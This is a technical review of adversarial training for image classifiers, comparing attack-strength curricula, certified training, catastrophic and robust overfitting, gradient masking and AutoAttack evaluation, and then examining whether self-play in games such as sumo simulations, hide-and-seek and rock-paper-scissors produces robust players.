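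Dynamic training still needs a preset schedule for its threshold. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead bases the length of each attack on when the model makes a mistake. If PGD is attacking a picture of a cat, the model might call it a dog after three steps. Further steps can push the picture so close to typical dog pictures that training the model to call it a cat makes it misclassify real dogs. The paper's method, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, stops the attack as soon as it succeeds, or up to three steps later. The attack needs very few steps to fool the model early in training and more as the model becomes more robust, so the difficulty rises without a preset schedule. Stopping early also saves computing time.

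Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the same kind of WideResNet, taking the first three rows from Wang and colleagues and testing their own models in the same way. These scores are several years old and useful mainly for comparing the methods with one another.

| Training | Clean | C&W | PGD, 20 steps | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 46.80% | 45.80% | 56.10% |
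| Curriculum (more steps) | 77.43% | 42.28% | 46.06% | 57.17% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 47.27% | 48.70% | 63.53% |
| Friendly, limit of 8 | 89.34% | 46.82% | 46.13% | 65.52% |
| Friendly, limit of 16 | 87.00% | 48.65% | 49.86% | 65.94% |

All the schedules look good against FGSM, the weakest attack. Against the stronger attacks, friendly training with the usual limit is no more robust than ordinary training, since its gains of 0.33 points under PGD and 0.02 under C&W are smaller than the variation between its own runs, which was about half a point. It does gain 2 points of clean accuracy. Dynamic training loses about 2 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.9 points under PGD, but only half a point under C&W.

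The last row shows the largest robust gains, but that model trained against changes twice as large, and the table has no ordinary model trained at that limit. On a smaller network, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training essentially failed once the limit rose above about 15, while friendly training still worked. Stopping attacks early may therefore help robustness indirectly, by allowing training with a larger limit. Zhang and colleagues also tried early stopping with TRADES, a stronger training method that penalises differences between a model's answers to the clean and the attacked picture. With the usual limit, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under C&W fell from 54.47% to 54.29%. In their survey, Bai and colleagues similarly conclude that these curricula improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness.

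Whether a method "preserves robustness" depends on the test. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and one attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. In their training method, every attack aims for the same minimum loss, but the size of the change to the image can vary. The method starts with a limit of zero on the change, raises the limit by 2, takes up to three PGD steps, and repeats until the loss reaches the target or the limit reaches its maximum. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs larger changes to reach the same loss.

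They usually set the target at a loss of 1.5, at which the model gives the correct class a probability of about 22%. Training failed when the target was above 2.2. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so attacks that reach such a high target leave the model doing little better than guessing.

Yu and colleagues also tested the easier and harder attacks separately. In one version, they kept the maximum at 8 and only weakened the attacks on pictures that already fooled the model. In another, they let the changes grow beyond 8. The table gives results for the best saved version of each model, always tested with a limit of 8:

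| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% |
| Easier attacks only | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% |
| Changes of up to 14, target loss of 1.7 | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% |

Training with easier attacks slightly raises the model's accuracy on clean pictures and under PGD, but lowers it by 2.7 points under AutoAttack. Friendly training uses a different stopping rule, but it also weakens attacks on pictures that the model already gets wrong, so it could have a similar loss that doesn't show up in its PGD scores.

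Letting the changes grow raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. The row shown is the best of 19 settings. The advantage was larger at the end of training, 47.17% against 42.88%, because ordinary adversarial training had lost more robustness by then (*robust overfitting*). When Yu and colleagues added their method to AWP, another remedy for that decline, the best version improved from 49.96% to 50.67%, but the same setting's final version was almost unchanged. As with friendly training at a limit of 16, their results table has no ordinary model trained at the larger limit, so the gain may come from the larger changes rather than their gradual growth.

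### Enlarging the permitted change

A simpler schedule starts the limit on attack size at or near zero and increases it to the target over part of training. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why this could help. They begin with a linear classifier, which scores each class by adding up weighted pixel values. Every non-zero weight gives the attacker something to exploit. If the limit is large enough, the classifier does best by setting all its weights to zero and ignoring the picture. Neural networks usually start training with weights close to zero, so they start close to a similar useless solution.

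The theorem does not cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw similar problems in experiments. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, networks facing a large limit had smaller gradients, moved less from their starting point, and reduced their errors more slowly. Late in training, the gradients stayed large and changed abruptly, because a tiny change in the network could make a completely different attack the most damaging one. Raising the limit gradually can help a network get away from its starting point, but the late-training problem remains once the limit reaches its target.

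Liu and colleagues compared a constant limit on attack size with one that rose linearly or along a smooth curve. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both rising schedules worked with a wider range of learning rates than the constant limit. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not give the same benefit, which suggests that the change in attack size mattered, not just a gentle start.

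On CIFAR-10, the size and kind of gain depended on the network. For VGG, the linear schedule raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, but robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.6% under the stronger of two automatic versions of PGD. For ResNet-18, clean accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.3%. This small gain in robustness held up under the other attacks tested, including one that doesn't use gradients.

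Their full method also repeats the schedule three times, resets the learning rate each time, and combines the three resulting models. It scored much higher, mostly because of the resets and the combination. With a constant limit, these two changes raised ResNet-18 from 42.7% to 49.0%, and adding the straight-line schedule raised it to 49.3%. Comparing only the full method with ordinary training would therefore overstate the effect of the rising limit, which contributed about 0.3 of the 6.6 points gained.

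Other studies of gradual increases have had mixed results. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. One found limited gains in ResNets, another found that both clean and robust accuracy improved in vision transformers, and a third found gains only at a very large limit of 24. These studies trained networks from scratch, which is difficult at a limit of 8 but usually possible. In two other settings, starting at full strength can prevent learning altogether.

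### Where a gradual start is close to a necessity

In *certified training*, the evaluator calculates what any permitted change could do, instead of searching for a damaging one. The common method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*. If a colour value is 100 and the limit is 8, the method treats it as a range from 92 to 108 and calculates a range for every later value in the network. For example, if a neuron adds twice an input between 4 and 6 and subtracts three times an input between 1 and 2, its output must lie between 2 and 9. If the correct class has the highest final score even in the worst case, no permitted change can make the network misclassify that picture. This proof doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

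The calculated ranges can be far wider than the real ones, because the method assumes that every input to a neuron can take its worst value at once. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how fast the ranges grow in an untrained network. With a common way of choosing the starting weights, a layer with *n* inputs per neuron multiplies the average width by $\sqrt{n}/4$. For a layer in the paper's experiments with 32,768 inputs per neuron, that is a factor of 45. After a few layers, the ranges can be so wide that any class could win, and the evaluator then rejects every picture.

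Training with such an evaluator also tends to switch neurons off, and a network with too many dead neurons can't classify well. Many neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. If a neuron's whole input range is negative, its output is always zero, so its output range has no width and the proof is easier.

For these reasons, certified training could diverge or get stuck without a long, gradual increase in the limit. When the limit is zero, the ranges have no width and training is ordinary classification. As the limit grows, the network can adjust its weights to keep the ranges narrow. One earlier method trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 passes and raised the limit over 900 of them.

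Shi and colleagues addressed the causes directly by choosing starting weights that keep the average width constant from layer to layer, normalising the values at every layer, and penalising both wide ranges and an excess of dead neurons. This let them cut training to 160 passes, with the limit increasing over 80 of them. They proved robustness on an average of 34.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8, compared with 33.4% for the method that used 2,000 passes. Clean accuracy was only about 48%, because requiring a proof constrains the network.

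Training still raised the limit on image changes gradually, but over a shorter period. On Tiny ImageNet, with a final limit of 1 and 80 passes in total, increases lasting 10 and 20 passes gave nearly the same share of images with robustness proofs, 17.6% after rounding. A very long increase may therefore be unnecessary if the network starts with reasonable ranges, at least for small changes to the images. In certified training, a gradual increase partly compensates for an evaluator that is too pessimistic at first, and better starting conditions reduce the need for it.

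Ngnawé and colleagues found a similar problem in *fine-tuning*, where developers take a network trained on a large general collection of pictures and adapt it to a narrower task. Most publicly available networks have had no adversarial training, so if fine-tuning begins with a full-strength attack, the network has to learn the new task and robustness at once, and it may learn neither. In 50-pass training runs with a limit of 4, one network needed about 10 passes to begin learning a set of everyday objects, 25 for car models, and more than 30 for aircraft models.

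Their schedule uses clean pictures for the first 12 passes, raises the limit steadily until pass 37, and then holds it at the target. The results below are for a vision transformer called Swin with a limit of 4:

| Task | Clean, fixed limit | Clean, rising limit | Robust, fixed limit | Robust, rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Car models | 60.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% | 43.2% |
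| Everyday objects | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |

Raising the limit on attack strength during training improved both clean and robust accuracy when a fixed limit had stopped the network from learning, but only clean accuracy when the fixed limit already worked. In tests of six networks on five tasks, the fixed limit still gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases at a limit of 4. The rising limit did better in nearly every case at a limit of 8, where fixed training mostly failed.

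This study also has better controls than most. When Ngnawé and colleagues chose a random limit for each pass, the networks often learned only the easier tasks. Varying the attack strength was therefore not enough, since large changes could still appear too early. When training jumped from clean pictures straight to the full limit, accuracy dropped back to its starting level and recovered only if the jump came early. Raising the limit steadily throughout training worked nearly as well as the best schedule. Together these results are good evidence that, for these networks, the attack has to start weak and grow slowly. Raising the limit only once clean accuracy had stopped improving also prevented the failures, but usually gave slightly lower robust accuracy than the preset schedule.

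The main weakness is that most scores come from a 10-step attack closely related to the 7-step attack used in training, with AutoAttack results for only one of the networks. Ngnawé and colleagues also recommend a new score, the average accuracy across all limits from zero to the target. This is reasonable if an attacker might make changes of any size, but the score depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness. On a set of dog breeds, the rising limit improved Swin's average from 44.2% to 48.5% even though its accuracy at the full limit fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

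### What the most robust classifiers use

Classifiers have reached high robust accuracy without training on attacks that strengthen step by step. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) collects AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for methods with and without a curriculum. Without one, TRADES reached 53.08% accuracy under attack and AWP reached 54.04%. Adversarial Training with Early Stopping, a curriculum method related to friendly training, reached 50.72%. The paper's own method scored highest, at 54.71%. Its curriculum gradually narrows the part of the picture whose pixels should affect the model's decision, but the method also replaces the usual attack with guidance from a second network, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of the curriculum.

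The list also includes 53.51% against AutoAttack for friendly training, but that figure probably comes from a different model than the 49.86% under 20-step PGD in the same row. A model should not do better against AutoAttack, which includes stronger versions of PGD, than against PGD alone. The networks in the list also vary in size, so differences of a point or two don't establish which training method is better.

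These scores are five years old, and none of these studies shows whether the most robust classifiers of 2026 use a rising schedule. A fixed limit was still standard practice, at least in fine-tuning, when Ngnawé and colleagues wrote in 2025. Their results suggest that it can be the better choice when the network is already robust. They repeated the aircraft experiment with a Swin network that had been adversarially trained before fine-tuning. With a fixed limit of 4, it reached 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary network with a rising limit. A rising limit increased the robust network's clean accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% but lowered its robust accuracy to 49.9%.

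## When does a model overfit to the attack it trains against?

In most of the experiments so far, a schedule changed robust accuracy by a few points. Training against an attack can also lower it by 40 points or more, sometimes within a single pass through the data, while the model's score on the training attack improves. This can happen because the attack is too crude or because its search stops working. Training can also go on too long, and even a well-trained model may later encounter a kind of change that the attack never made.

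### Sudden collapse under one-step attacks

FGSM needs much less computation than PGD because it calculates the harmful direction only once. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used it to train a CIFAR-10 network in about 12 minutes. The network classified 85.18% of clean pictures correctly but 0% under a 50-step PGD attack, a failure they called *catastrophic overfitting*.

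*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a similar run. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only against FGSM would have thought the model was becoming more robust.

FGSM finds the worst change only if the harmful direction stays the same all the way to the limit. These invented figures show a network's error as an attack pushes a picture further in the direction that FGSM chose:

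| Size of change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error before the collapse | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Error after the collapse | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Before the collapse, a jump of 8 reaches the highest error. Afterwards, the peak is at 4, so the same jump overshoots it and lands on a picture that is easier for the network than the original. PGD moves 2 at a time, so it climbs to the peak and stays near it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a real network trained at a limit of 8. After the collapse, its accuracy under FGSM was low for changes of 2 but surprisingly high for changes of 6.

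Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured whether gradients still shared a common direction by comparing the gradient at each picture with the gradient at a random point nearby. A score of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. In a network with four filters, they traced the problem to one filter that had become an edge detector and greatly amplified small amounts of noise. Switching it off raised the score from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a single cause in deeper networks.

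Attacks other than FGSM also cause this collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it with a one-step version of DeepFool, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it with two-step PGD at larger limits.

### Preventing the collapse

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point within the limit can prevent the collapse and adds little compute. With a step of 10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 46.06%, but with a step of 16 accuracy was 0% again. Stopping the original run before the collapse gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

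They suspected that the random start helped by making the changes to training images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to change every colour value by exactly 8, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so PGD doesn't need changes of varied sizes to work well. They also ran FGSM without a random start but with a step of 7 instead of 8. Its robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start therefore seems to help mainly by making the average change smaller, which keeps FGSM's single calculation more accurate.

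Training could start with FGSM, which is accurate early on because untrained networks have well-aligned gradients, and switch to PGD before a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion discuss such a proposal by Wang and colleagues, but consider the evidence for it inconclusive and point out that in the worst case it takes as much computation as using PGD throughout. Gradually enlarging a one-step attack looks less promising. With a random start, FGSM training worked at a limit of 9 and collapsed to 0% at 10, so a schedule that climbed to 10 might only delay the failure.

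Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when its gradients at nearby inputs point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at a limit of 16, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the size of the attack instead. It checks how much the gradient changed between the start and end of the last attack, and takes smaller steps when the change was large. They tested it on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which several older remedies fail:

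| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM (more random noise) | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| AAER (penalises abnormal attacked pictures) | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |

The older methods used the settings that had worked best in earlier studies, which puts them at a disadvantage on a new dataset. But Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings and found none that did well on PathMNIST without losing much performance elsewhere.

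The SORA paper attributes part of the method's success to variety, since SORA also picks a random step size for each colour value. But in the paper's own PathMNIST results, removing the random sizes barely changed accuracy under ten-step PGD, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adjustment to the gradient lowered it to 17.23%. This is good evidence for matching the attack to the network's current state, but not for moving from easy to hard. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its largest permitted step almost from the beginning.

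Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its robustness throughout, at 44% to 46%. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, the network lost about three quarters of its robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Because the loss barely changes, training does almost nothing to move the weights back.

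Pan's remedy tests the network with ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best, a running average of the weights replaces the current weights. Two of four runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of four did with it. The four runs with the safeguard averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost equal to the 50.49% that a slower multi-step method reached with averaged weights.

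The evidence is still thin, because Pan calculates that four successes in a row are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard is also sensitive to timing. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset its weights a single pass later and finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The safeguard also fails with plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan used it with a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures.

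### A slow decline under a strong attack

A better attack does not prevent every kind of overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD and found that robustness on new pictures peaked and then declined, even as the networks kept improving on attacked training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the learning rate first dropped, halfway through training. Rice and colleagues called this *robust overfitting*. They measured it as robust error, the share of pictures that the network gets wrong under attack:

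| Pictures | Attack limit | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping at the right moment would recover the whole difference, but using the test pictures to choose that moment would be cheating. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and kept the version of a ResNet-18 that did best on them. Its robust error on the test pictures was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best version at any point, so early stopping recovered nearly all of the difference. Several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or blending pictures together, did no better than early stopping when used alone. Only adding unlabelled pictures as well as stopping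 early gave a clear improvement, lowering the error to 40.2%.

These results cast doubt on some earlier comparisons of training methods. Rice and colleagues got a robust error of 42.3% from ordinary adversarial training just by stopping early, which is lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same kind of network and the same attack. TRADES had looked like a large advance on ordinary adversarial training. The 8.2-point gap between the best and last CIFAR-10 versions is also about twice the gain from the best curriculum in the previous section's WideResNet comparison, though the networks and training settings differ. A study that compares the best version of its new method with the last version of the old one can easily mistake the benefit of early stopping for a benefit of the schedule.

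Why robustness declines is less clear. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) suggests that late in training, a network stops using features that several classes share, such as wheels for cars and trucks, and relies more on features specific to one class. The paper also compares attack limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and finds more severe overfitting at the larger ones. Most schedules reach their largest limit well before training ends, so the final passes, when overfitting is a risk, use the limit at which it is most severe.

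A schedule might still reduce the decline, as Yu and colleagues' growing attacks did. A larger limit alone seems unlikely to explain that improvement, because larger limits made overfitting worse in the 2025 comparison. The improvement may instead come from using weaker attacks on pictures that are hard for the network.

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for up to 200 passes without catastrophic overfitting, but robustness declined slightly when they trained for more than 30 passes.

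### When the attack's search stops working

Developers who process pictures before classifying them can accidentally introduce gradient masking, which hides damaging changes from the attack without removing them. Rice and colleagues mention thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, as one of several such defences that later attacks defeated.

Training can also produce masking without any special processing, because the training loss falls when the attack fails to find harmful inputs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes catastrophic overfitting as a network learning to fool FGSM. Testing with a few extra attack steps may not expose the problem. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the network. Each of the three steps changed a colour value by 2, so the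 attack could move it by at most 6 from its starting value.

The size of the permitted change sometimes makes masking obvious. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image the same mid-grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues were surprised that networks could still appear to learn at this limit and above. If a network has a low error there, the attack must be failing to find the grey image.

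One remedy is to borrow attacks from other networks. In *ensemble adversarial training*, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced, the training data includes pictures designed to fool several models. The network being trained can distort its own gradients, but this has no effect on attacks that use another model's gradients. But Bai and colleagues note that ordinary networks often make similar predictions and can be vulnerable to the same changes. The borrowed attacks may therefore be less varied than one would expect from their number.

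A rising schedule can hide masking if the training attack is also used to decide when to raise the difficulty. A network that has learned to make a five-step attack fail through masking will look ready for six steps. More steps may expose the weakness, or the network may learn to make the longer attack fail the same way. One network from Curriculum Adversarial Training resisted almost no attacks except those it had trained on. Checking progress with a different and stronger attack, as Pan's safeguard does, makes it less likely that masking will be mistaken for robustness.

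### Changes that the attack never makes

A network can be robust to everything its training attack could do and still fail when the change is slightly larger. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network on MNIST at a limit of 0.3. It classified 91% of digits correctly under attacks of that size, but only 15% at 0.4. Training at 0.4 from the start failed to reduce the error much, so they tried two staged versions. One took a network already trained at 0.3 and continued at 0.4, and the other raised the limit gradually from zero:

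| Training limit | Clean | Attacked at 0.3 | Attacked at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 throughout | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradually from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

Both staged versions covered the larger size, and the single jump did almost as well as the gradual increase. Starting from a network trained only on clean pictures did not work, so the network seems to need some robustness before it faces the largest changes. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, raising the limit gradually gave poor robustness or overfitting. Continuing from 8 to 16 raised accuracy under attacks of size 16 from 18% to 32%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 75%.

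It is easier to extend training to larger changes of one kind than to changes of a different kind. The usual limit applies to each pixel separately. Another common limit, called $\ell_2$, applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, an attacker can turn 25 pixels from black to white, because $\sqrt{25 \times 1^2} = 5$. A per-pixel limit of 0.3 allows none of those changes, so training with that limit never includes them.

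Under an $\ell_2$ attack of that size, Shaeiri and colleagues' network trained at 0.3 classified about 30% of digits correctly, and a staged network trained up to 0.4 classified about 60% correctly. Some robustness therefore carried over to a different kind of change, and more carried over after staged training. The larger final limit may explain the gain, though the staged start made training at that limit possible. Neither network had to deal with rotation or blur, so the result provides little evidence about those. A schedule that only strengthens one kind of attack gives the network no direct practice with another kind.

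### Why the test attack has to fit the defence

Testers have to design a new adaptive attack for each defence because defences interfere with an attack's search in different ways. To get past rounding, for example, the attacker can apply the rounding when the network classifies the picture but ignore it when calculating the gradient, which restores a usable search direction. *Obfuscated Gradients* broke several defences this way, but the method would not work against a defence that hides its gradients differently.

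Adaptive attacks take skill and effort, and developers have an incentive not to try too hard to break their own defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum test. Before that, each team could choose its own attack, number of steps and step size. AutoAttack fixes these in advance, which leaves developers much less room to choose badly. It combines two versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square, which changes random square patches and doesn't use gradients. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein tested most of the recently published defences and found that only methods using extra unlabelled data beat standard PGD training. Developers who had claimed to beat it with other defences had overestimated how robust those defences were.

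The choice of test can still change which method looks best. Pan compared the new method with two earlier fast ones, LIET and NuAT, on CIFAR-10:

| Method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| Pan's method | 54.63% | 50.45% |

LIET leads by more than a point under PGD but comes last under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores are close together, so their ranking isn't very reliable, but PGD overestimated the robustness of all three methods by at least 4 points.

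AutoAttack's separate results can also help diagnose masking. If Square fools a network on pictures where both versions of PGD fail, the gradients are probably misleading. On Pan's networks, FAB and Square found almost nothing that PGD had missed. Another check is to make the attack larger and see whether accuracy falls. Ngnawé and colleagues describe this as an informal test with no agreed measure. But Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed network would have failed it, because the network did better against changes of 6 than against changes of 2.

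AutoAttack isn't an adaptive attack, because its makers designed it without knowing how a new defence would work. It also tests only the kind and size of change that the tester selects. It is still needed at the end of training, even if checks that use less compute are run along the way. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high score under ten-step PGD on the separate pictures while its robustness on the test pictures disappeared, and Pan knows of no measurement on the separate pictures that would have revealed the loss.

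## Does self-play make players robust?

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the policy, so it gets stronger as the policy improves, without an engineer or a preset rule having to strengthen it, as happens with image attacks. Developers have trained players of Go and video games this way, and more recently language models that set problems for one another or attack one another. Go is the best-studied test of whether self-play produces robustness. The Go programs play far better than any human, but they also lose to strategies that amateurs can beat.

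### A copy is an opponent of matching strength

In a symmetric game without draws, a policy beats an exact copy of itself half the time. By the earlier variance argument, a copy therefore gives a strong learning signal at every skill level. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) call this a "perfect curriculum" in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*.

In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues had to add extra rewards early in training. They trained simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged humanoid, to play physical games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In one game, two players race to goals on opposite sides, and both lose 1,000 points if neither arrives. Two untrained humanoids are evenly matched, but neither can walk, so both get the same penalty every time and learn nothing from it. The researchers therefore gave extra points for basics such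 as standing and moving forward, and reduced these to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. Players that kept getting the extra points throughout training lost clearly to players that didn't. The sumo wrestlers that kept getting them learned only to stand up and move to the centre of the ring.

After this start, the players learned skills that they were not directly rewarded for, including blocking, ducking, tackling and, in one wrestler's case, stepping aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged.

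Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, saw longer chains of moves and countermoves in a game of hide-and-seek. Hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and seekers got the reverse. Players could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no reward for touching them.

| Games played | New behaviour |
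|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far away |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

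Each behaviour responds to the one before it, so the order came from the game rather than from a designer. But competition alone didn't produce the sequence. With less variation in the starting layout, fewer stages appeared, and with small training batches the players never got as far as locking the ramps. *Neural MMO* (2019), which describes a simulated world for large numbers of competing agents, similarly calls competition "a curriculum magnifier", not a curriculum in itself.

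Both teams also tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks. Bansal and colleagues exposed an agent trained in sumo wrestling to wind, which it had never faced in training, and counted the steps before it fell or left the ring, up to a maximum of 500. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. Wrestling evidently taught the agent something about balance, but the walker had never had to resist a push, so the test doesn't show that an opponent teaches balance better than random shoves would.

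Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek players further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek players did slightly better than both on three tasks. But they learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, and ended at the same level, even though hiders had practised something close to this for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that hide-and-seek training transferred ways of representing the scene but not the skills themselves.

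These are modest gains, and they concern new tasks. Neither test looked for an opponent that could beat the finished player.

### Going round in circles

A player that beats its previous version has not necessarily improved. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns the best response to the one before it. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but the policy never gets better. This can happen in any game that is *non-transitive*, meaning that strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

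*Fictitious play*, which George Brown described in 1951, changes one thing. Each new version answers the average of all the earlier ones. If the first version plays rock, the next two play paper, the three after that play scissors, then three play rock, and so on. (When two answers are equally good, the policy switches to the one it didn't just play.) The individual versions still go round in circles, but their average settles down:

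| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1/9 |
| 18 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1/18 |
| 90 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 1/90 |

In the last column, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the opponent is assumed to know the mixture and play the best response to it. That opponent would gain 1 per game against any single version.

Game theorists call this quantity *exploitability*. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

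$$e(\sigma)=\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,\sigma)-v$$

Here $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average payoff of a player using strategy π against σ, and *v* is that player's average payoff when both sides play perfectly, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy with zero exploitability may not win much against weak opponents, but it averages at least *v* against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such strategy plays each move with probability 1/3.

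Self-play has a guarantee, but only under certain conditions. The game must have two players and be zero-sum. Each new version must be the best possible response to the average of the earlier ones. The process must run long enough, and the player must then use the average rather than the latest version. Ordinary self-play against the current copy meets only the first condition.

Bansal and colleagues tested how much the choice of past opponents matters. They trained sumo wrestlers against opponents from different parts of the training history and then had the wrestlers fight one another. The table gives average win rates. Many fights were draws, so the figures don't average 50%.

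| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The latest 20% of versions | 40% | 36% |
| The latest half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest opponent, usually the strongest, worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid. This counts against the simplest strictness schedule, in which each stage replaces the one before. Very old opponents helped the ant but not the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant is a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over by itself.

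They also found that players trained for a very long time adapted to one opponent's habits and did badly against players from a separate run. Three policies were trained together, each playing against past and present versions of all three. This produced a humanoid that clearly beat the best of three trained alone. Training together made little difference for the ant, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants.

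### Pools of opponents and players that look for weaknesses

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) extend fictitious play to games that need neural networks. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the method. PSRO keeps a pool of policies, plays them against one another, and records the average results in a table. A rule then uses the table to choose a mixture of the pool's policies. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and the new policy joins the pool.

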